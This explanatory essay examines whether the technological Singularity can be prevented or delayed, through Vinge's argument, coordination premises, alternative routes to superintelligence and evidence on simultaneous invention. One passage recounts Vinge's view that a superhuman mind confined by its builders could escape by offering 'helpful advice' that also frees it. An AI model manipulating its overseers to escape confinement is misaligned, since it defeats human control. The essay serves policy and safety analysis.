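# Whether the Singularity can be slowed or stopped

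## The claim that the Singularity cannot be prevented

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical progress, so that earlier experience no longer predicts what follows. The intelligence might be a computer program, a network of machines and their users, or a human being with an improved brain. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and since the 1990s it has usually come with the claim that nobody can stop the Singularity. The argument is that too many technologies lead to it, too many people are working on them, and anyone who holds back loses the lead to someone who does not. Critics answer that governments have held back dangerous technologies before, that present artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a few scarce inputs, and that rivals who fear the same thing can agree to wait.

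### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers today mostly use the word "superintelligence", meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields.

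If machines can improve machines, the result is a chain of improvements, but an explosion also requires each round to take less time than the one before. Suppose every redesign brings the same proportional gain, the first takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then last 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, which add up to four years, though in practice some physical limit would cut the series short. If every round takes two years, growth is only exponential. If designers use up the easy improvements first and the rounds get longer, growth slows down. Good's definition does not determine which of these would happen, because that depends on how hard the successive design problems turn out to be.

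Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the Singularity and popularized the idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first printed piece on it. People still argue about *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. It described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, by any of four routes, from computers to biology. Vinge saw no reason why these entities would not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", which is the fast case in the arithmetic above.

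Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would just be a glut of technical riches. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress speeding up. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

AI now does a growing share of AI research. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic calculates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, though Claude runs no part of the measured work fully on its own. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models,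 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers attribute much of the speed-up to AI itself. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

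Some people in the industry think the Singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". If he is right in Vinge's sense of the word, it is too late to prevent the Singularity, and only its pace is still undecided. But Vinge's test is whether greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and according to Anthropic's own figures, people still take part in all the research the company measured. The feedback Good described has started, but it does not yet run without people.

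### Vinge's case that nobody can avoid it

In his 1993 essay, Vinge took up the question "Can the Singularity be Avoided?" and first considered that it might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued that a thinking machine was impractical. Vinge also described an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants broadly agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain. They disagreed about the brain's raw computing power, though most accepted an estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons have far more computing power than generally believed, in which case existing computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

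If that last group, Penrose or Searle was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none that ever "woke up". He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age, and also as the end of progress. This outcome looks much less likely now than it did in 1993, because chips kept improving well past the early 2000s and AI systems now do part of the research on their own successors.

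Vinge then claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", the line for which people remember the section. He held that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Every advance in automation, he argued, gives its owner such a large competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

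Much of this argument's force comes from the fact that every advance in automation brings the advantage it describes. A bank wants a better fraud detector, an army wants a better planner, and each purchase pays for itself. Together, such purchases lead to superintelligence even if no buyer wants it. Any ban has to set a limit somewhere in a long series of profitable steps, and the next step past the limit will always be profitable too.

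Vinge used the same reasoning against a milder restraint proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler's idea was to build superhuman machines but confine them, physically or by rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous version. He thought physical confinement would fail too, because a mind running a million times faster than its jailers would have years of its own time to think up "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

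This creates a difficulty that Vinge did not resolve. The argument from advantage reaches the Singularity only if the last step, like the earlier ones, benefits whoever takes it. But he also insisted that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A machine that its builder cannot control is of doubtful benefit to anyone, including the builder. One can repair the argument by basing it on beliefs instead of facts, since a developer will go ahead if it *thinks* it can keep control or that the danger lies in waiting. Good, for example, wrote that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, a line that appears at the top of organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. But beliefs can change as evidence of danger comes in, so an outcome that depends on them is not inevitable.

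Vinge called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but he qualified this by adding that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and argued that people have the freedom "to establish initial conditions" so that events go less badly than they might. He did not claim to know how best to do this. One candidate was intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence through tools, interfaces or biology instead of building a separate machine mind, but he ended up unsure that it was any safer. He also admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing the Singularity from a thousand years away instead of twenty. In his section on avoidance, he does not discuss whether people could delay it for part of that time.

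### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, and granting that greater-than-human intelligence is possible at all, the case looks like this:

1. Several technologies lead to greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Several actors (companies, governments, research groups) can pursue each of them.
3. Each actor gains by going ahead, compared with standing aside while others continue.
4. No actor can stop all the others.

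It follows from these points that no single actor, whether a scrupulous laboratory or a cautious country, can prevent the Singularity by abstaining from the work or by forbidding it within its own reach.

It does not follow that the actors together cannot prevent it. Take ten companies, each able to build the machine. If one stops, nine carry on, and this is true whichever company stops. If all ten stop, nobody carries on. The four premises hold in both cases, so they cannot tell the two apart. A shareholder with a tenth of the votes cannot block a merger, and six such shareholders can. To get from "no one of them can" to "they cannot", the argument needs a further premise:

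5. No group of actors large enough to matter can agree to stop and hold one another to the agreement.

Almost all of the dispute is about this fifth premise, which needs a different kind of evidence. That evidence concerns whether the parties can see what the others are doing, what they can do to one that cheats, and how much time they have to do it. Premise 3 does not support the fifth premise, because it only compares going ahead with being the only one to stop, so an actor that would rather race than lose can still prefer that everyone stop.

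Vinge's remark about all the governments of the world is an answer of sorts, but it describes shared fear rather than an agreement. His reason, that someone else will get there first, gets weaker as fewer others remain. If every government forbids the work, the only ones left to do it are governments that cheat in secret and private groups that evade their own governments. How likely a government is to cheat in secret depends on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The risk from private groups depends on how much a small group can do with resources it can hide. Many of the projects that Vinge listed as steps towards the Singularity were within reach of an ordinary computer science department in 1993. The closer the decisive work is to projects of that size, the more plausible premise 5 looks. If the work needs large amounts of compute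 (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI), hiding it becomes much harder.

Vinge was also not certain that the competitiveness behind premise 3 is fixed. In *Technological Singularity*, a shorter version of the essay, Vinge (1993) blamed "evolutionary baggage" for the human habit of seeing competition as deadly, and suggested that much of this deadliness may be unnecessary in a world where losers pick up the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. If coming second is less harmful than people fear, waiting is also less risky than they fear.

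### Preventing, halting and delaying

Even with the fifth added, the premises support a conclusion about whether the Singularity ever happens, but not when, because they contain no dates. It therefore helps to distinguish three verbs. To *prevent* the Singularity is to ensure that it never happens, to *halt* is to stop work for a period, and to *delay* is to make the event happen later than it otherwise would. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this was not a delay, because nobody had held the work back and his forecast was simply too early.

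Current proposals from AI companies are about halting or delaying. In a 2026 report quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist at a given time, so that institutions and safety research could keep up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal in November 2026, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Laboratories would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This would cause no delay if laboratories met the milestones early, but an indefinite halt if they never met one. Neither Anthropic nor Pachocki has proposed preventing the Singularity, so the claim that it cannot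 be prevented does not address their proposals.

Restraint means deliberately developing a technology more slowly than one could. A single developer, a single country or many countries together can exercise it, and who does so matters as much as what they are trying to achieve.

Premises 1 to 4 apply in full to a single developer. It cannot prevent the Singularity, and can delay it only by about the length of its own lead. If the front-runner is six months ahead and stops, the runner-up arrives about six months after the front-runner would have. The delay is longer if the runner-up had been relying on the front-runner's ideas. A country can do more, since its laws bind every developer on its territory, but the delay it can cause is still limited to about its lead over foreign rivals. Prevention becomes conceivable only if many countries act together, and the argument that it is impossible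 even then rests on premise 5.

A ban on superintelligence could delay the Singularity even if it could not prevent it. Suppose all the countries able to build a superintelligence agreed to a ban that had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years (0.95 to the tenth power) and about a 0.6% chance of surviving a hundred. The ban would almost certainly fail eventually, unless the yearly risk shrank fast enough as it aged, but it would last twenty years on average, so it would not be pointless. The Singularity itself might be delayed by less than twenty years, because chips and methods could keep improving during the ban, giving whoever broke it a better starting position than anyone had when it began.

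## Many technical routes to greater-than-human intelligence

To prevent the Singularity permanently, people would have to block every technology that could lead to it, since any one of them would be enough. Vinge called the variety of possible means "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if one path fails, the others remain open. On this view, a government that closed every AI laboratory would only shift the work to other fields, such as brain implants or genetics.

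Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large computer networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that user and machine count as one mind, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Bostrom's list covers the same routes and adds whole brain emulation, copying the working structure of a brain into a computer. These five routes have advanced by very different amounts since 1993.

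### Machines, and networks of machines and people

Developers on the AI route can train programs to do intellectual work, including designing better programs, without knowing how the brain does it. This route is well ahead of the others, since AI already leads about a quarter of the measured research at Anthropic. None of the other four routes has yet produced anything that speeds up its own development in this way.

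In the network route, the superhuman mind would be a group of people and programs, none of which is superhuman on its own. Vinge classed this and the interface route as intelligence amplification. He thought amplification was very likely much easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He suggested mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and software to make a committee smarter than its members. He expected the most from the Internet, where progress was fastest.

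For centuries, companies and scientific fields have done things that no member could do alone. This has not led to runaway growth in intelligence, because their members still think and talk at human speed. Only the machines in these networks improve quickly. In the early 2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. If the same happens in research, the network route will become the AI route, and a halt to AI would stop most progress on both.

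### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three jobs. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the subject's death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. They then trace each neuron through the stack of images to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model with the same wiring and tune it until its activity matches the recordings.

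They use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the inner causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

A faithful copy of a person would be about as clever as that person. Its owners would have to run it faster, make many copies or alter it to get something superhuman. Vinge called the sped-up kind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would make a mind much more capable, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Still, ten thousand fast copies of a good chip designer might well be enough to drive technical progress, which is all that the definition of the Singularity requires.

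The largest complete map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe it in *A connectomics milestone* and write that mapping a human brain is "not yet possible". A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly. In mammals, researchers have reconstructed only fragments. Zanichelli and colleagues report one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and a similar piece of human cortex, about 0.00007%. People had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human piece.

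The same report estimates that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain, with roughly 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The actual costs would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. The images of a human brain would also fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression.

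Enough money and time could in principle solve all that, since work on a preserved brain isn't urgent. Recording the activity of a living brain is harder. No team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep this out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. Without such recordings, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

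In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", over a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its antennae and ate banana. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined existing models of about 140,000 fly neurons and of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes touch and taste signals to the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons, and turns their activity into commands such as "go forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company notes that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from the model.

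A critique published within weeks, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model without changing the video much. The video is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's mind, although the link between brain and body is useful engineering. Eon wants to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Stanford plans to build a digital twin of the human brain using data collected over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether it is feasible or useful.

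### Brain implants

A brain implant records electrical signals from neurons, and software translates them into commands for a computer. To make someone superhumanly intelligent, the implant would have to exchange information with the computer so fast that the computer's memory and calculation became part of the person's own thinking. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A tap into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but he considered it far harder to add a new high-speed path to the brain than to use an existing one. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

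Current brain implants are for medical use. Silverman reported in November 2026, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, that US regulators had cleared Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, the stage that can lead to an application to sell the device. Just over thirty people had taken part in the company's work by then. A competitor quoted in The Debrief's *Neuralink set to launch high volume brain implant production* takes Neuralink's plan for "high-volume" production to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising towards the low thousands.

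According to Neuralink's own figures, reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people using a computer mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, and one paralysed participant passed 10 within a week. This is a great gain for the participant, but it amounts to regaining the use of a hand. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits per second for a rival implant in the company's own benchmark tests, which leaves open whether a person could use such a channel.

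Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, doubts that adding electrodes to the brain would speed up thought. He draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people type, move, perceive and remember at about 10 bits per second. This rate measures how fast a person chooses among possible outcomes, such as which key to press, so pressing the same key harder does not raise it. If choosing is the slow part, extra electrodes will make the signal cleaner without making thoughts come faster. Jiang is also sceptical about loading skills into the brain, because a pattern copied from one pianist would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

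*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection to the limit by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think it holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which handles much more information. The objection doesn't help the implant route much, because that route needs faster deliberate thought. Jiang leaves open whether the brain contains a faster inner stream of plans that a better implant could reach, but nobody has measured one.

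### Selecting and editing genes

Embryo selection is the biological technique closest to use. A laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos created through in vitro fertilization, then adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a score that predicts a trait. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

How much this could raise intelligence is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Brothers and sisters differ by about half the genetic variation found in the whole population, and the best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the score accounts for a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, the expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is

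1.54 × 15 × √(R²/2).

With a share of one third, the formula gives about 9 points, the upper bound that Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* from 2016 and 2017 data. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, estimates that an ideal score of the current kind could yield at most 6 points, which corresponds to a share of about 14% in the formula.

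Companies already sell such predictions, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes the ethical concerns about one of them, Nucleus Genomics. Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, so it is not directly comparable to the other estimates. Parents who do not select get an average embryo, so the expected gain from selection is about half the gap, or some 7 points, if the predictions are right.

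Nine points would take an average child to an IQ of 109, which about a quarter of people already exceed. Larger gains would need either the editing of many genes at once or a method Bostrom discussed, in which technicians grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's stem cells, cross them and select again, repeating this for several generations. A Herasight representative quoted in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* said that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". With either method the children would then have to grow up, so an embryo chosen in 2027 would not turn 25 until about 2053.

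### The chance that at least one route succeeds

If the routes are independent, so that success or failure on one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The many-routes argument is most persuasive when no single route is likely to work but the Singularity is still likely to happen. For example, if five independent routes each had a hypothetical 30% chance of success, the chance that all five would fail would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%, so the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83%.

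If three of the five routes need the same input and governments withhold it, two routes remain and the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. That single measure blocks all three routes, so governments do not have to find and block each technology separately.

A shared requirement lowers the chance that at least one route succeeds, even if nobody blocks any of them. Suppose all five routes need some common condition, such as continued growth in computing power, which has a 50% chance of holding. Each route has an independent 60% chance of success if the condition holds and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or just under 50%, because the routes tend to fail together.

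Vinge wrote that the first three of his routes depend on improvements in computer hardware, which is a reason to doubt that the routes are independent. The fourth depends on hardware indirectly, since genetic scores come from computer analysis of very large collections of DNA. Withholding chips would not necessarily stop all four, however, because scoring ten embryos takes an ordinary computer and an implant needs little more, while training frontier AI takes whole data centres. The routes that need very large amounts of compute are AI, networks (to the extent that they run on AI) and the emulation of human brains. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments might be able to withhold them.

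That leaves implants and genetics, and 30% looks too high for either. If each has a 5% chance of producing greater-than-human intelligence in the period that interests us, together they have about a 10% chance. Nobody knows the real figures, but a weak route adds little to the total, so the argument from the number of routes needs several promising ones.

The routes also depend on one another's research, so blocking AI would slow the alternatives to it. AI already traces the neurons in brain slices, but Januszewski and Jain write that verifying and annotating a fly's brain still takes years of human effort, which better AI would shorten. AI could also help with decoding brain signals and with genetics.

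### When the fastest route is closed

The date of the Singularity depends on which route gets there first. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that AI would take 10 years, brain emulation 40 and genetic enhancement 60. If nobody interferes, the Singularity comes in year 10. If governments permanently block AI, it comes in year 40, a delay of 30 years. Blocking emulation as well would delay it another 20 years. Blocking only emulation and genetic enhancement would not delay it, because AI would still arrive in year 10.

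Opponents of a halt can fairly say that other routes limit how long slowing AI can delay the Singularity. If AI would otherwise be ready in year 10 and brain emulation in year 40, slowing AI by five years delays the Singularity by five, but slowing it by fifty delays it by only thirty. The maximum delay is the gap between the fastest route and the second fastest, and on present evidence that gap is wide. The other routes have so far produced a simulated fly that cannot learn, a brain-controlled cursor about as fast as a mouse, and a possible gain of 6 to 9 IQ points.

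Blocking AI would change the gap. If the forty years for emulation assumed help from advanced AI, emulation might take sixty without it. But money and talent would also move from AI to other fields. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so if even a small part of the AI workforce joined them, the field would grow to several times its present size. I don't expect these two effects to cancel out exactly, and the second is a bigger problem for anyone planning a very long halt.

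Uncertainty about how long each route will take also brings forward the expected arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Suppose emulation and genetics each have an even chance of taking 30 or 50 years, independently of each other. Each takes 40 years on average, but there is a three-in-four chance that at least one takes 30, so the first arrives after 35 years on average. More routes make an early arrival more likely.

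### Choosing the order

Bostrom accepted that people will probably develop every important technology that is possible, unless scientific work effectively stops, but he still saw a use for policy. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. In a 2002 paper on existential risks he used the example of nanotechnology, where it would be better to have defences before many independent powers have the weapons.

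Speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones does not require anyone to ban a technology forever. It also avoids part of the problem of competition, because a single country or rich donor can speed up a protective technology even if every rival carries on as before. Slowing a dangerous technology still takes cooperation, at least among those closest to developing it.

It is hard to predict which technologies will speed up which others. Bostrom worried that a push for brain emulation would hasten AI instead, because engineers would use a partial understanding of the brain to build brain-like AI before any emulation worked. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees a possible benefit in this spillover, since AI with a more human-like design might have less alien motives. Both may be right, in which case the net effect would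 depend on how much of the brain's structure engineers understood when they began to copy it.

### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime writers on the dangers of AI, make the most ambitious proposal of this kind. In their 2025 book, they call for halting AI development while researchers raise human intelligence, so that the enhanced people can work out how to make a superintelligence safe. As Carlsmith explains, they think even today's geniuses are not clever enough to solve this problem, known as alignment.

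The main objection to enhancing biological brains is the time it would take. Carlsmith expects more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the work. AI might speed up the development of methods, but the enhanced people would still work at the speed of human thought, and there would be few of them. If the method is embryo selection, the halt has to last at least 25 years. A ban with a 5% risk of collapse each year has about a 28% chance of lasting that long. Enhancing adults would take less time, but no one knows how to do it.

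Emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and its owners could speed up and copy the resulting minds. Carlsmith thinks trustworthy human emulations are still quite far away, though a great increase in effort, or help from AI, could bring them much closer. But the halt would then have to allow a good deal of AI work and the compute to run the emulations, so it could not be complete. He expects capable AI systems for alignment research to arrive sooner than emulations in any case, and considers them more promising. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view, and much of the disagreement is about whether people can trust such systems before anyone has solved alignment.

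Enhanced people might also seek power. Carlsmith points out that the usual reasons for fearing this of a capable AI apply to capable humans too. Vinge worried about "a rather sinister elite", and suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with an evolutionary history of fighting. However, people have long experience of living with other people, including very clever ones, and none of living with a superintelligent machine. That experience would be less relevant to greatly enhanced people than to modestly enhanced ones, but modest enhancement might not be enough to solve alignment.

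If the enhancement worked well enough, it would be one of Vinge's routes. His definition of the Singularity covers people who far outthink today's best scientists and drive technical progress, just as it covers machines that do so. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would therefore delay the Singularity and change who brings it about, but not prevent it.

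## Many inventors: what simultaneous discovery shows

Vinge's case depends on several actors each being able to bring about the Singularity, so that stopping one achieves little. The history of invention gives some reason to expect this. People have often made the same invention independently, within a few months or years of each other. Sociologists call such cases "multiples". If almost every important invention had a second inventor close behind the first, a company that gives up work on AI merely lets another finish it.

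### The technology tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest recent version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They picture technology as a tree in which each invention grows out of earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before learning to grind lenses. They argue that people discover this tree and cannot redesign it, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor.

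The tree shows only which inventions must come before others. Telescopes require lenses, but people who have lenses won't necessarily build a telescope. The argument also depends on the claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible, which Barnett and colleagues support with multiples, inventions that different people made independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to produce the world's aluminium, in which aluminium oxide is dissolved in molten cryolite and a current is passed through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office for nearly the same telephone. Bell's papers were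 the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

They also give an example from AI, inferring from the chip company Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Their other evidence is that isolated societies end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilization had been developing separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency, the number zero, and a monarch with tax officials. (Spain had its zero from India by way of the Arab world, so the comparison is really between the Americas and all of Eurasia.)

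Barnett and colleagues make their strongest claim only for technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They cite several failed bans as evidence, and exclude human cloning because its benefits come too slowly for it to be a fair test. They are writing about machines that can do all human work, which is not quite the same as superintelligence, but the reasoning applies to both. They also concede that people may be able to delay such a technology.

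Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and engineers with doubts about automating everyone's work are easier to hire if they believe refusing would change nothing. This doesn't make the argument wrong. But the essay also describes the only real choice as hastening the change or waiting for others to start it. If engineers can hasten full automation by joining Mechanize, they can delay it at least a little by staying away.

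### Counting the multiples

The idea that inventions are inevitable is much older than Mechanize. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. For example, at least six men claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

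The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, and he noted that people had discovered the phenomenon itself many times. He thought discoveries made by only one person were the exceptions that needed explaining. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), partly because the second discoverer often leaves no trace. Kelly quotes a 1949 note by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who had begun on some questions, saw that several others were following the same line, and turned to something else.

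The psychologist Dean Simonton later merged Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, which gave him 1,546 cases. As Kelly tells it, Simonton counted how many of the discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The numbers fell off in the pattern known as a Poisson distribution, which describes rare chance events that have many opportunities to happen. If each possible discovery has on average μ independent discoverers, the share with exactly k of them is

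P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Under this formula, discoveries with three discoverers are μ/3 times as common as discoveries with two, so if a list contains a third as many triples as doubles, μ is 1. Kelly takes the formula's good fit to mean that luck largely decides who discovers what, as one would expect if discoverers were interchangeable.

But the formula also gives a value for k = 0, the discoveries that nobody makes. With μ = 1, 37% of possible discoveries have one discoverer, 26% have several, and 37% have none. We can't check that last figure against a list of multiples, because everything on the list has at least two discoverers. Other chance models reproduce the doubles and triples equally well but give different figures for how much goes unfound. Simonton's pattern is therefore consistent with people missing a great many possible discoveries or hardly any.

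Brian Potter avoided part of this problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by starting with a list of about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and then looking for rival inventors. For 105 (55%), he found that someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38%), a second inventor had succeeded or come close. The rate varied little over time or between fields.

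Potter had to judge whether each pair of inventors was independent, which is often hard. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after getting one of Goodyear's samples. Potter's data also still cover only inventions that somebody made. His figures are lower than one would expect from Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams arrive at nearly all significant new technologies almost simultaneously. Lemley adds that the real exceptions often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

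### Ordinary ideas and important ones

For ordinary research the rate is far lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to measure it. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit almost every finished model in a shared database before publication, so duplicate work is visible there. Two teams had done the same work on 2.9% of proteins. The rate is lower still among US patents. From 1998 to 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors, equal to about 0.02% of the patents from that time.

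Clancy uses such figures to estimate what happens if a discoverer drops an idea. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an ordinary discovery in any given year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

Important ideas attract many more people. The most popular cluster of related proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10% instead of 2% or 3%, the chance that an idea goes undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that we are fairly sure to find the major ideas that other knowledge builds on, but not the minor ones. The ideas most at risk are those whose importance people see only after they are discovered.

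This part of the evidence favours the determinists. Large companies have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence, so its invention does not depend on a chance discovery. A developer that drops out cannot expect others to ignore the idea for twenty years.

The evidence on *how soon* inventions arrive once they are feasible is less helpful to them. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) summarizes a later study in which Potter used Claude to work out how much earlier people could have made a wide range of inventions. It found that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed a light, strong engine. Such engines appeared around 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, which Marginal Revolution counts as only just behind. Fifteen years is short in the history of technology, but a delay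 of that length to superintelligence would be longer than the whole period from the first GPT model to now. Some other inventions came much later than they could have, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

### The completion conjecture and its condition

Bostrom's view of technology, mentioned earlier, is known as the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that efforts to develop science and technology do not cease.

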